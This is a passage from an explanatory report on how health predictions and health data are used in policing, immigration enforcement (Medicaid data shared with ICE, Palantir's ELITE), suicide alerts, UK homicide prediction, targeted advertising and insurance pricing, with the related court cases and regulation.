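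Some evidence favours the Narx Scores. In 2021 Gerald Cochran and colleagues compared them with pharmacy patients' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use, and concluded that the scores could serve as a useful first screen. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* describes the agreement as only fair, with notable numbers of false positives and false negatives. That may be enough for deciding which patients to ask more questions, but Cochran's study does not support using the scores to refuse treatment or open an investigation. It also did not test the Overdose Risk Score.

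### What police can see in prescription databases

Bamboo Health says NarxCare is not intended for law enforcement, but that each state decides who may use its prescription data. Some states require a warrant or court order, while others let officers search the database if they have an open investigation. Federal drug agents can often avoid the stricter rules. Oregon, for example, required a court order, but in 2017 a federal appeals court held that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could use an administrative subpoena instead.

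In 2013, a Utah detective investigating the theft of morphine from ambulances looked up the prescription histories of all 480 employees of a fire service. Prosecutors charged two of them with prescription fraud unrelated to the theft, and later dropped the charges. Utah's legislature then required police to get a warrant for such searches. The detective's search did not involve a predictive score.

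Police and prosecutors also use the data to look for doctors who prescribe too freely. They have good reason to, since some clinics did sell prescriptions, and no single patient's file would reveal it. Qlarant, a company whose partners include the FBI and the DEA, told KFF Health News that its algorithms flag questionable prescribing, that nobody has independently reviewed them, and that they make some errors. Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, believes such a system contributed to the case against him. Officers raided his office in 2016 because of his prescribing, and he lost his licence. A jury acquitted him of every charge more than six years after the raid.

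Such investigations can also affect patients who never come under suspicion. *Dosing Discrimination*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that doctors refuse or abandon patients with high scores because they fear the DEA. It also states that NarxCare draws on criminal records and histories of sexual trauma. Bamboo Health denies that NarxCare has ever contained either.

### How Medicaid data reached immigration officers

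Medicaid covers more than 78 million people, and its files contain recent home addresses, which immigration officers want. For years the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, did not share patients' data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for deportations. The government told people who enrolled that it would not use their information that way, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*.

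That changed in June 2025, when CMS gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, data on enrollees from several states. According to Associated Press reporting that Cox summarises in 404 Media, two advisers to the health secretary ordered the transfer over the objections of CMS officials, who had 54 minutes to comply. A formal agreement in July listed names, addresses, Social Security numbers, ethnicity and race, and also mentioned bank account numbers and internet addresses. Its stated purpose was to identify and locate foreign nationals in the United States.

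People without legal status generally cannot enrol in federal Medicaid, but the programme pays hospitals for some of their emergency care, including births. The Medicaid database can therefore include the current address of a woman without legal status who has had a baby in hospital.

The government's best argument is that Congress has already settled the matter with a federal statute under which other agencies "shall" give DHS, on request, any information they hold on the identity and location of foreign nationals. DHS argued as well that people living in the country unlawfully have little claim to keep their addresses from it because the law already requires them to report where they live. It told the press that it also wanted to check that such people were not receiving Medicaid benefits. That would justify an eligibility check, which doesn't require sending addresses to deportation officers.

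### The court case

Twenty-two states sued, and in August 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the use of their data. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, he saw nothing unlawful in principle about DHS obtaining data from other agencies, but found that the agencies in this case had dropped a long-standing policy without weighing the consequences.

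After the agencies put their reasons in writing, the judge allowed part of the sharing on 29 December. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) let ICE receive citizenship or immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number, and only for people "not lawfully residing" in the country. If CMS could not separate those people's data from everyone else's, it could not share the data at all. HIPAA did not bar the sharing, because its police exceptions cover immigration enforcement. The judge wrote that it was hard to imagine a legitimate need for patients' medical information. His limits protected only the states that had sued, and ICE faced no limits on data from the other 28 states, as the Bangor Daily News (2026) reported.

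Data on people without legal status proved difficult to separate from data on others. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire* (Bove, 2026) reports that KFF, a health research organisation, had warned that nobody could identify people without legal status if CMS's data resembled the data available to researchers. CMS sent ICE data on the people its database listed as non-citizens, a group that includes green-card holders, refugees and students on visas. A transfer on 7 January 2026 contained data on millions of people, many of them in the country legally. Another file, of refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.

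Government lawyers told the states in February and March that ICE had not loaded the data into its enforcement systems or used them in any operation, according to emails quoted in the Attorney General of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026). They also said that ICE could filter the files down to people with a final deportation order. But CMS could have filtered the data before sending anything if ICE had supplied a list of those people and asked only for their addresses.

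At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). The judge warned that the government could not use the data if it could not be careful with them. In late May he ordered a temporary pause after officials admitted that the January transfers had gone beyond his earlier order.

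ICE was supposed to delete the improper files. In July the government admitted that CMS had mistakenly sent ICE the file on millions of people again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. A day after deleting that copy, ICE found that about half a dozen users still had the January copy. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reported that ICE had also sent the file to its contractor Palantir, a data analytics company, in a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir said it had deleted the file on the government's instructions and does not use customers' data for its own purposes. An ICE official conceded in a sworn statement that the agency could not be sure it had found every copy.

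In the latest ruling, on 3 September 2026, Judge Chhabria held that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of people with valid visas (Becker's, *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). The government wanted data on almost everyone without permanent status. Chhabria was sceptical about including holders of Temporary Protected Status, which lets people from countries in crisis stay for a limited period, or people protected by the DACA programme because they arrived as children. He told the two sides to negotiate an agreement covering people in the country lawfully but temporarily. In a separate case, a New York judge refused to block a wider plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

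### Addresses with a confidence score

Palantir built Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), a program that ICE officers use to decide where to look for people. According to 404 Media's *'ELITE'*, which draws on internal ICE material the outlet obtained, the program maps potential deportation targets and shows a dossier on each, along with a "confidence score" for the person's current address. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other sources. Officers use the map to find places where many people they might detain could be living.

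ELITE's score is an inference about where someone lives. The health system supplies only a record, and ELITE predicts nothing about anyone's health. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes the program's language processing as generative AI that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, which are often hard to read. The department first presumed the system to be "high-impact" and then determined that it was not.

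The best argument for ELITE is that fresher addresses make officers less likely to go to the wrong home when they are looking for a particular person. This depends on the score being accurate, and no published test shows that it is. Even if a score of 80 means an 80% chance that the person lives at the address, officers who visit 50 such addresses will find the wrong household at about ten of them. In *ICE using data and probability*, Biometric Update asks whether such a score can satisfy the legal standards for warrants and arrests. The question is more pressing when officers choose a neighbourhood because the map marks many people there, since they will also meet people who are not marked.

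The link between Medicaid data and particular arrests remains unproven. ICE's own material lists the health department as a source of addresses, and Palantir received the January file, but the government denied in March that it had used the data it received after the December order. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported the states in court, accepts that agencies have to collect data to provide services, but sees a danger when the government combines the data for unrelated purposes. The July admissions support a narrower version of this objection, because ICE could not say where all the copies were once they had spread.

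### When a suicide alert brings the police

Some software makes health predictions that lead police to visit people's homes. In 2017, Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicide risk. Human reviewers checked flagged posts and could call emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide over the previous year.

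When someone is streaming a suicide attempt, the case for calling the police is overwhelming, because officers can arrive within minutes and counsellors cannot. The harder cases involve people who are only sad or joking. The New York Times reported in 2018 on a woman in Ohio who was visited by an officer after Facebook alerted the police. She told him she was not suicidal, but he said she had to go to a hospital anyway, either voluntarily or in custody.

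Facebook has not published what happened to the 3,500 people, so nobody outside the company can say how many were in danger or how many the visits helped. Schools have released more. Many American districts use programs such as Gaggle, which scan what pupils write on school accounts. The Associated Press obtained ten months of alerts from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, and reported in 2025 that officials had dismissed almost two-thirds of some 1,200 as non-issues. Some were homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospital examinations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in real danger, but the figures don't say how many. A survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology in 2022 found that 44% of teachers knew of pupils at their school whom police had contacted because of monitoring software. (The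 survey covered all flagged behaviour, including threats and drugs.)

A police visit prompted by a suicide alert carries risks. About one in five people shot dead by American police since 2015 had a known mental illness, according to The Washington Post's database, though most of those encounters did not start with a suicide alert. A visit can also lead to the person being handcuffed or billed for hospital care, or reveal a teenager's sexuality to their parents. Suicide prediction models have a low positive predictive value in the general population, so most of the people exposed to these risks would not have harmed themselves.

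The experience of crisis lines suggests that platforms would do better to offer at-risk users a counsellor first and call the police only if an attempt is under way. The US 988 line says that fewer than 2% of its calls need the emergency services, because trained counsellors can usually help over the phone. The share may be higher among people flagged by software, since people who call have chosen to talk. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring ChatGPT users at risk of self-harm to the police, to protect their privacy. A month later it said that it would try to contact the parents of at-risk users under 18, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

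### Britain's homicide prediction project

Police who attend a suicidal person usually write a report, and that report can later become data for another prediction. In January 2023, for example, the UK's Ministry of Justice started a Homicide Prediction Project to see whether new data and methods could better identify people likely to kill. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, obtained the project's papers through freedom of information requests. The ministry's agreement with Greater Manchester Police covers data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including "health markers", which are police records about mental health, addiction, self-harm, suicide, vulnerability and disability. According to the papers, the ministry expected these markers to have "significant predictive power".

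Statewatch reads the papers as showing that the data include victims, witnesses and missing people, but the Ministry of Justice disputes this. In its reply to an earlier request, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), the ministry said that everyone in the study had at least one conviction before 2015 and a full probation assessment, and that it had acquired police data only on them. Both accounts could be partly true, because a person with a conviction may also appear in police files as a victim or as missing. But the ministry's letter calls the local police data only "crime data" and does not mention health markers.

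The Ministry of Justice and Statewatch also disagree about the project's purpose. The ministry said the project was purely research, that no assessment would affect any individual, and that it had no plans to give predictions to the police. Statewatch points to a reference in the papers to the system's "future operationalisation". In its *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024), the ministry said it had carried out no internal reviews of the project. No harm to any individual is documented.

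There is a reasonable public-safety case for the research. Probation officers have to judge how dangerous people are, and British courts and prisons already use OASys, an assessment system with statistical risk scores. If a better method exists, using a worse one leads to avoidable deaths. Researchers should find out whether a new method is better by testing it on old data, without acting on the results.

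Homicide is hard to predict because it is extremely rare, even among people with convictions. Suppose that 200 of 500,000 people will kill someone in the next few years, and that a model correctly flags 80% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 160 people who will kill and 24,990 who will not, so more than 99% of those flagged would not kill anyone in that period. Extra supervision for about 25,000 people would be expensive, and detaining them would be indefensible.

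Health markers also depend on who has had contact with the police. Someone whose family could afford a private clinic may have no marker, while someone with the same illness whose neighbour dialled 999 has one. A model trained on convictions can then associate such contact with danger. According to Statewatch, the ministry's own research found that OASys's predictions were less accurate for Black offenders than for white ones. If people learn that a call about self-harm can raise a homicide score, some won't call.

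### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. As in the GDPR, profiling can cover a person's health. The Act's preamble lists nationality, number of children and level of debt among the characteristics that cannot justify such a prediction on their own. The ban does not cover AI that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

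The Act does not apply to policing in Britain. If a force in the EU ran a homicide model and acted on the score alone, the ban would probably apply. If a probation officer used the score together with interviews and a case file, the system would more likely be classed as "high-risk", which the Act permits subject to requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Whether the ban applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely". A human who nearly always agrees with the score adds little protection, just as doctors only slightly reduced the hospital algorithm's bias.

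Most of the other systems in this section would fall outside the ban even in Europe, since they do not predict crime. Suicide is not a crime in EU countries, an overdose score concerns a patient's death, and ELITE estimates an address. Opioid scoring comes closest to predicting crime, because *Dosing Discrimination* describes risk scores for "diversion", the offence of passing prescribed drugs to other people. A European police force would probably break the law if it investigated patients solely because of such a score.

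## Health data and inferences in targeted advertising

The health data used in targeted advertising mostly come from ordinary web pages and apps, whose owners install code that reports every visitor to advertising companies.

### From a symptom page to an advert

Suppose the woman from the invented clinic note later opens a hospital web page called "Low mood in pregnancy". The page contains a **tracking pixel**, a piece of code that an advertising company supplies to website owners. It makes her browser contact the company's server in the background. The request usually includes at least her internet address and the address of the page (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *User Information Sharing and Hospital Website Privacy Policies*). Here the page's address alone reveals the topic. If she then presses a button to book an appointment, the pixel can report that too.

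To connect this visit with her other activity, the company needs an **identifier**, such as a number stored in a cookie, the advertising identifier on her phone or her email address. Websites often scramble, or hash, email addresses before sending them, which hides them from strangers. But the same address always produces the same scrambled string, so Facebook can still find her account by hashing its own users' addresses and looking for a match.

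The company can now put her in an **audience segment**, a list of people who have something in common, such as having read about pregnancy in the past month. It has a record of her visit, but the label "pregnant" is an inference that it would also apply to a midwife or a student who had opened the same page.

A **lookalike audience** lets an advertiser reach people who never visited its site. The advertiser uploads a list of its customers, and the platform uses a model to find other users who resemble them. If the customers are patients, the platform is in effect estimating which other users might also be patients.

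A woman's visit to a news site starts an auction to show her an advert. The site sends a description of the page, her device and any identifiers to companies that bid for advertisers. They look up what they know about her and reply with bids within a fraction of a second, and the highest bidder's advert appears. The losing bidders also receive the description. Facebook runs its own auction and does not tell advertisers who saw an advert, but if she clicks on one shown only to people with depression, the advertiser can tell that she was in that group.

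### Why the inference is worth money

The most an advertiser should pay to show one advert is roughly

value = (chance that the viewer has the condition) × (chance that a person with it buys because of the advert) × (profit per sale).

Suppose one in 1,000 viewers with the condition buys because of the advert, and each sale brings a profit of $200. If 2% of viewers have the condition, the expected profit per thousand showings is $4 (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 × $200). If a health inference raises that share to 30%, the expected profit rises fifteenfold to $60, although 70% of those viewers don't have the condition.

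The factor of fifteen assumes that nobody without the condition buys the product. If people without it buy at a tenth of the rate of those who have it, the value rises only about threefold. The lower figure fits sleeping aids better than insulin pumps. Advertisers also overestimate the gain when they count sales to people who would have bought without the ad.

### Measured tracking on hospital websites

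*Prevalence of Third-Party Data Tracking by US Hospital Websites* found advertising trackers on all 61 hospital websites it examined in 2021. Google's tracking software was on 89% of the sites and Facebook's on 66%, and 23% used services that record a visitor's session. A larger study in Health Affairs found third-party tracking on 98.6% of the websites of 3,747 hospitals, according to the Journal of AHIMA's *Third-Party Data Tracking on Hospital Websites Raises Patient Privacy Concerns*.

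McCoy and colleagues repeated the measurement between November 2023 and January 2024 on the websites of 100 randomly chosen hospitals. They found that 96% of the sites sent visitors' data to outside companies, and that the typical site sent it to nine. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be anywhere from 90% to 99%, so the result is not evidence of a fall since the earlier study. The researchers could find a privacy policy for only 71 of the sites, and 40 of those policies named a company that received data. The policies averaged more than 2,500 words and required a college reading level.

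These near-universal figures overstate how much health information leaks, because McCoy and colleagues tested home pages, and a visit to a hospital's home page reveals very little. Trackers are more worrying on the pages where patients book, register and log in. In 2022, 33 of the top 100 US hospitals had a pixel that told Facebook when a patient clicked to schedule an appointment, according to The Next Web's *Hospital websites are still leaking patient data to advertisers*. The article also describes a test that Bloomberg and the security company Feroot published in May 2026. They found trackers on the login or registration pages of nine of the ten largest listed US health insurance, hospital and laboratory companies. On about 15% of a broader group of health websites, trackers on login pages could read what people typed, though the test did not establish that anyone had collected it.

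Trackers may also make other leaks more likely. *Beyond the click* (Atasoy, McDonough and Zhang, 2025) used archived copies of hospital websites from 2012 to 2023 and found that hospitals with pixels had a 1.4 percentage point higher chance of a data breach the following year, against an average of 3%. Pixels that the hospitals ran themselves showed no such link. Part of the result may be circular, because some hospitals reported the pixel itself as the breach. Advocate Aurora Health did so in 2022 for 3 million patients, and Community Health Network did so in 2023 for about 1.5 million.

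Hospitals use the code to see which adverts bring in patients and which pages people abandon. Atasoy and colleagues note that many hospitals lack the staff to build their own tools. A hospital that runs its own analytics can learn most of this without telling Facebook who visited.

### Does a page visit count as health information?

In December 2022 HHS warned hospitals that an IP address linked to a visit to their website could be protected health information under HIPAA. It later tried to distinguish visits by their purpose, although a hospital's server receives the same request for a page whatever the reason for the visit. In an example quoted by the law firm Troutman Pepper, a student who reads a hospital's list of cancer services for a term paper reveals nothing about his own health, but a patient who reads it to get a second opinion does.

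Hospital associations sued, and in June 2024 a federal judge in Texas ruled that HHS had exceeded its authority in how it treated web pages that need no login. But in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, revived a suit accusing the optician Eyemart Express of passing customers' information to Meta. It held that the lower court had read HIPAA's definition of identifiable health information too narrowly, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Revives Facebook Users' Eyemart Wiretap Suit*. Although patients cannot sue under HIPAA, the definition matters in wiretap cases. Federal law lets one party to a conversation share it unless the purpose is a crime or another legal wrong. The plaintiffs argue that illegally disclosing health information is such a purpose.

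### What companies shared and what they paid

HIPAA does not cover most apps and health websites, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states have brought the main cases against them. McGraw and Mandl cite a study of 36 apps for depression or quitting smoking, in which 29 sent data to Facebook or Google and only 12 disclosed this accurately.

| Company | What regulators said it shared | Kind of data | Outcome |
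|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx, drug coupons | Medicines and conditions, with contact details, to Facebook, Google and others | Records | $1.5 million penalty (2023) |
| BetterHelp, online therapy | Email addresses and answers to a health questionnaire, to Facebook, Snapchat and others | Records, then a lookalike model | $7.8 million, mainly for refunds (2023) |
| Monument, alcohol treatment | Sign-ups for therapy or medication, to Meta, Google and others | Records | $2.5 million penalty, suspended because it could not pay (2024) |
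| Healthline, health articles | Titles of articles that readers had opened | Records that imply a diagnosis | $1.55 million (2025) |

GoodRx made lists of people who had bought particular medicines, including drugs for heart disease and high blood pressure. The FTC said GoodRx uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook to show them health adverts. The FTC applied a rule that requires companies not covered by HIPAA to notify people of health data breaches, and it treated deliberate sharing without permission as a breach. GoodRx admitted no wrongdoing and said it had dealt with the problem years earlier.

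BetterHelp is the clearest documented case of a lookalike audience built from patients. It had promised to keep clients' information private, but according to the FTC, it told Facebook to find people similar to those who had been in therapy, which brought in tens of thousands of paying users and millions of dollars. Hashing the email addresses gave clients little protection, because BetterHelp uploaded them so that Facebook could recognise the clients. BetterHelp called its practices standard for the industry, and the hospital studies make that claim plausible. Each penalty was less than 1% of the company's 2022 revenue, so the penalties alone were unlikely to deter anyone, but the FTC also barred both companies from sharing health data for advertising.

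The Healthline case concerns inferences drawn from what people read. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the site had shared article titles such as "You've Been Newly Diagnosed with MS. What's Next?" with advertisers, along with data that could identify the reader. Healthline held no medical records on these readers, but advertisers could infer a possible diagnosis from the titles. Investigators also found that the site kept sharing data after readers had used its opt-out tools. Bonta relied partly on purpose limitation, arguing that readers would not expect a site that informs them about a disease to tell advertisers they might have it. The settlement forbids Healthline from sharing titles that suggest a diagnosis, though it may still show adverts.

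### The Flo Health verdict

The period-tracking app Flo sent its users' data to Meta between 2016 and 2019. The FTC's 2021 settlement with Flo imposed no fine but required it to notify users and obtain consent in future. Users then sued Flo, Google and Meta. The *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the transfer worked.

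Flo had installed Meta's software development kit, a package of ready-made code that app developers use to count users and measure adverts. New users had to complete a survey that began by asking whether they wanted to get pregnant or just track their cycle. Each time a woman pressed "Next", Flo's code called Meta's, which sent her answer to Meta's servers. For some questions, such as when her last period began, Meta learned only whether she knew the answer. When the survey ended, Flo calculated where she was in her cycle, and Meta also received this, as a day number and a label such as "pregnancy".

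That last item was a health prediction made for the user, and Flo is one of the few documented cases in which an advertising company received an inference itself. Meta's code also collected device and advertising identifiers so that Meta could match the data to Facebook profiles, even when the woman had no profile.

Meta argued that its terms forbade developers to send health data and that Flo chose to send it anyway, according to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*. This argument has some merit, since Flo named the events and wrote the code that triggered them. But Judge James Donato had earlier found evidence that Meta kept trying to collect the same information after Flo tried to remove Meta's software development kit, and that Meta used the data commercially. On 1 August 2025, after about three hours, the jury found unanimously against Meta.

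The users won against Meta under a wiretapping law from the 1960s. Their claim against Flo under California's medical confidentiality law looked much weaker, because the judge doubted that Flo counted as a health care provider, or its users as patients, under that law. Flo settled before the jury could decide the claim. The wiretapping law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping*. Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reported an estimate by a lawyer for the users that there could be 1.6 million claimants. At one violation each, damages would total $8 billion.

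The other defendants, Google, Flo and the analytics company Flurry, settled for far less, $59.5 million in all, according to the users' lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow (*Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*). In October 2026 the judge said he would approve the deal, but cut the lawyers' fee request (*Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*, Law360).

Patients are now making similar claims over pixels on health care websites. In autumn 2026 a federal judge in California let Facebook users sue Meta as four classes, despite objections that their circumstances differed too much (*Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*, Law360). The ruling did not decide whether their claims are valid. The allegations cover both websites and apps (*Meta Accused of Tracking Patients' Medical Appointments, Prescriptions, and Health Conditions*, IBTimes UK, 2026). Meta's lawyers have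 argued that a pixel is lawful in itself and that website developers are responsible for what they send (Courthouse News).

Judge William Orrick had asked beforehand how anyone could value a product that has no market (*Meta class bid turns on value of health data*, Daily Journal, 2026). Insurance leads do have a market, and researchers bought some from data brokers for under $3 each, but a lead with a phone number is a different product from a log of visits to a hospital page.

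Other judges have ruled both for and against plaintiffs. One allowed a claim against the pharmacy company Express Scripts to proceed (*Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Another refused to certify a class against Planned Parenthood, calling the users' attempt to offer evidence common to the class "speculation and conjecture" (*Class Cert. Denied In Planned Parenthood Tracking Tech Row*, Law360).

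A California appeal in July 2026 was more closely related to health predictions. Patients allege that the hospital group Adventist Health let Meta and Google collect their information through its websites, and the proposed groups include people who used its online health risk assessment. Such tools estimate a person's risk of disease from answers about symptoms and habits. The court found that the case should go forward as a class action, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Class certification warranted for hospital's alleged use of tracking-pixel software* (2026). The patients have not yet proved their claim, and even if they do, Meta may have received their answers without the resulting score.

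### Washington's law on inferred health data

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, is broader than the laws behind these cases. It protects "consumer health data", meaning information linked to a person that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. The definition expressly includes health information that a company derives from other data, by algorithms or any other means. The Act does not cover data that HIPAA protects.

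A company needs a person's consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service she asked for, and separate consent to share them. Selling them requires a signed authorisation, which expires after a year. The act also bans companies from using "geofences", virtual boundaries that let them detect phones, within 2,000 feet of a health care facility to track visitors, collect their health data or send them adverts related to those data.

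The state attorney general's guidance uses the retailer Target to show how the act treats inferences. In 2012 The New York Times reported that Target was assigning customers a pregnancy score based on purchases such as unscented lotion. The score is health data under the act, although a lotion purchase normally is not. HIPAA would not protect the score, because a retailer calculated it.

People can sue under Washington's My Health My Data Act through the state's consumer protection law, but they must show an injury to their business or property, which is difficult when the harm is embarrassment. In the first such suit, Maxwell v. Amazon.com, filed in February 2025, the plaintiff alleges that Amazon's code inside other companies' apps collected phone locations without proper consent. The act covers location data that could reasonably indicate an attempt to obtain health services, so the case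 raises the question of how much a company may collect before anyone draws an inference from the data. Covering every location trace because it might include a clinic would turn the act into a general privacy law. But if the act covered only inferences already made, a company could keep all the location data and infer what it needed later.

The European Union's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing adverts based on profiles that use health data, as defined by the GDPR.

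### Chatbots with medical records and adverts

OpenAI introduced a health feature for ChatGPT in January 2026 and said nine days later that it would begin testing adverts. It has said that it stores health conversations separately and does not train its main models on them. It said advertisers would not see conversations, adverts would not influence answers, and none would appear near sensitive subjects such as physical or mental health. Meta started using conversations with its assistant to choose adverts in December 2025, though not in the EU or Britain, and says it excludes what people say about health. Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of adverts. The Next Web reports that Amazon designed its health assistant to operate within HIPAA's rules.

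The separation helps protect a medical record that a user uploads to the health feature. It does less for someone who mentions their health in an ordinary chat, as users did in about 21% of the conversations donated to Zaman and Hoque. If a company's software recognised 95% of such conversations and excluded them from advertising, about 11 of every 1,000 conversations overall would still contain health data that it had missed.

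A filter based on topics also misses inferences from conversations that never mention health. A woman who asks for ginger tea recipes, then loose dresses, then a pram that folds with one hand has probably revealed that she is pregnant. OpenAI said it would match adverts to the current conversation and, for users who allow it, to past chats. It can therefore show her adverts for baby clothes the next day without breaking its rule against adverts next to health questions. Washington's act would cover the inference if OpenAI made one about a user there, but a system that only predicts which advert she will click may never explicitly label her as pregnant.

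None of this shows that a chatbot company has used medical records to target adverts, which for now is a fear. *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that OpenAI received a subpoena on 12 June 2026 from New York's attorney general on behalf of a coalition of states. The Next Web (2026) put the number of attorneys general at 42. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, listed advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and models' tendency to flatter users among the subjects, as quoted in Political Wire's *OpenAI investigated by state attorneys general* (2026). OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively. It also said that it does not allow adverts that target children, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user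 harm* (Condon, 2026).

Few people seem to discuss the sharing of health data with third parties. When Nayan and colleagues sorted Reddit posts that raised worries about AI in health care, only about half a percent were mainly about such sharing, while nearly a third concerned human oversight. People may accept the sharing, but they may equally be unaware of it. Judging by the hospital privacy policies, finding out about it is hard.

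### Benefits and harms

Supporters of health advertising argue that it tells people about treatments they would otherwise miss, and good evidence supports part of this claim. The economist Bradley Shapiro compared neighbouring US counties that received different amounts of television advertising for antidepressants. More advertising led to more prescriptions and fewer missed days of work, and he estimated that the gain in wages far exceeded the cost of the adverts. However, these adverts were broadcast to everyone in an area, so the benefits did not depend on anyone's health data. Targeting could make such campaigns cheaper and reach people with rarer diseases, for which television advertising is wasteful.

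The second argument is that adverts pay for free services, including reliable health articles, but the value of tracking to publishers is disputed. In a 2019 Google experiment, large publishers earned about half as much from visitors whose cookies Google had disabled. That year, Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti estimated from one media company's sales that a cookie added only about 4% to the price of an advert. Most of the extra money may go to the companies between the advertiser and the website.

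The disclosures are well documented, but their later effects on people usually are not. No regulator showed that a GoodRx customer lost a job or an insurance policy because of what Facebook received. For many people the harm is the disclosure itself, and the Flo jury did not need to find any other. Some people have described further harm. The journalist Gillian Brockell wrote in The Washington Post in 2018 that she kept seeing baby adverts after her son was stillborn. Advertising companies had correctly inferred her pregnancy but did not notice that it had ended. Losing the date from a clinic's note can cause the same error, because a past condition then appears to be current.

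Accurate inferences can be especially harmful to people with addictions. Someone who searches for help with drinking may be glad to see a clinic's advert, but a shop that delivers alcohol can use the same label to target him. The highest bidder wins the advertising auction, and a company may earn more from a relapse than a clinic earns from a new patient. In 2017 Google restricted adverts next to searches for addiction treatment, after reports that brokers were using them to find patients and sell them on to clinics. It later readmitted certified providers. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the betting company Sky Bet had marked a customer with a gambling addiction as someone to win back. In January 2026 California's privacy agency fined the data broker Datamasters $45,000 for failing to register, and said the company had resold lists of people with conditions including drug addiction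 and Alzheimer's disease for targeted advertising.

Those cases involved search terms, betting records and brokers' lists, and none shows how often such targeting happens or how many people relapse because of it. A platform could test the effect of such adverts by randomly withholding gambling and alcohol adverts from some users who had looked for help, then comparing their spending with that of similar users who still saw them. Only the platforms and the sellers have the data to do this.

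Advertisers can keep much of the benefit without tracking people by choosing which pages to advertise on. If 30% of the people who open an article for the newly diagnosed have the disease, a drug company that buys space beside it gets the same fifteenfold gain, and the website doesn't have to disclose who read the article. The company can no longer follow those readers to news sites, where space is cheaper, or look for people similar to them. It would pay somewhat more for its adverts, and the website that published the article would probably receive more of the money.

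## Health predictions in insurance pricing

Insurers have long predicted illness and death as part of underwriting, in which they assess an applicant's risk to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. A life insurer can do this by asking an applicant whether she smokes, or by using a model to predict depression from her phone call.

### One price or two

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a year of cover, and 900 will claim $500 each on average while 100 will claim $5,000. Expected claims total $950,000, so an insurer that can't tell the groups apart has to charge everyone $950, ignoring its own costs and profit.

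That price is nearly twice what a low-risk applicant expects to claim. Cautious people may pay it for protection against an unusually bad year, but others will go without insurance. If 300 low-risk people leave, the remaining 700 cost $800,000 to insure and the price rises to $1,143. If another 300 leave, it rises to $1,625. At worst, only the 100 high-risk people remain, and they pay $5,000 each. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of people who expect high claims to buy more insurance than others when the price does not reflect their risk.

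Suppose an insurer buys a health score with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and charges each person the average cost of their group.

| | High-risk people | Low-risk people | Total claims | Price each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | $422,500 | $3,380 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | $527,500 | $603 |

The 45 low-risk people the score wrongly flags pay nearly seven times their expected cost. The 20 high-risk people it misses pay about an eighth of theirs. Everyone else in the unflagged group saves $347 compared with the shared price. Total claims are still $950,000, because the score only changes who pays them.

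An insurer may feel forced to use such a score because its competitors do. If one company offers unflagged applicants $603 while its rival still charges everyone $950, the rival will end up with the 125 flagged people and lose an average of $2,430 on each. The prices in the table can also change if the 45 mistakenly flagged people know they are healthy and refuse to pay $3,380. The flagged group would then contain only high-risk people, and its price would rise to $5,000.

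A more accurate score flags fewer low-risk people by mistake, but each of them pays more. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, only nine low-risk people would be flagged, and they would pay about $4,611 each.

### Which insurers may price by health

The rules depend mainly on the type of insurance.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | Banned for most plans | Allowed for private policies that supplement the NHS | Varies by country |
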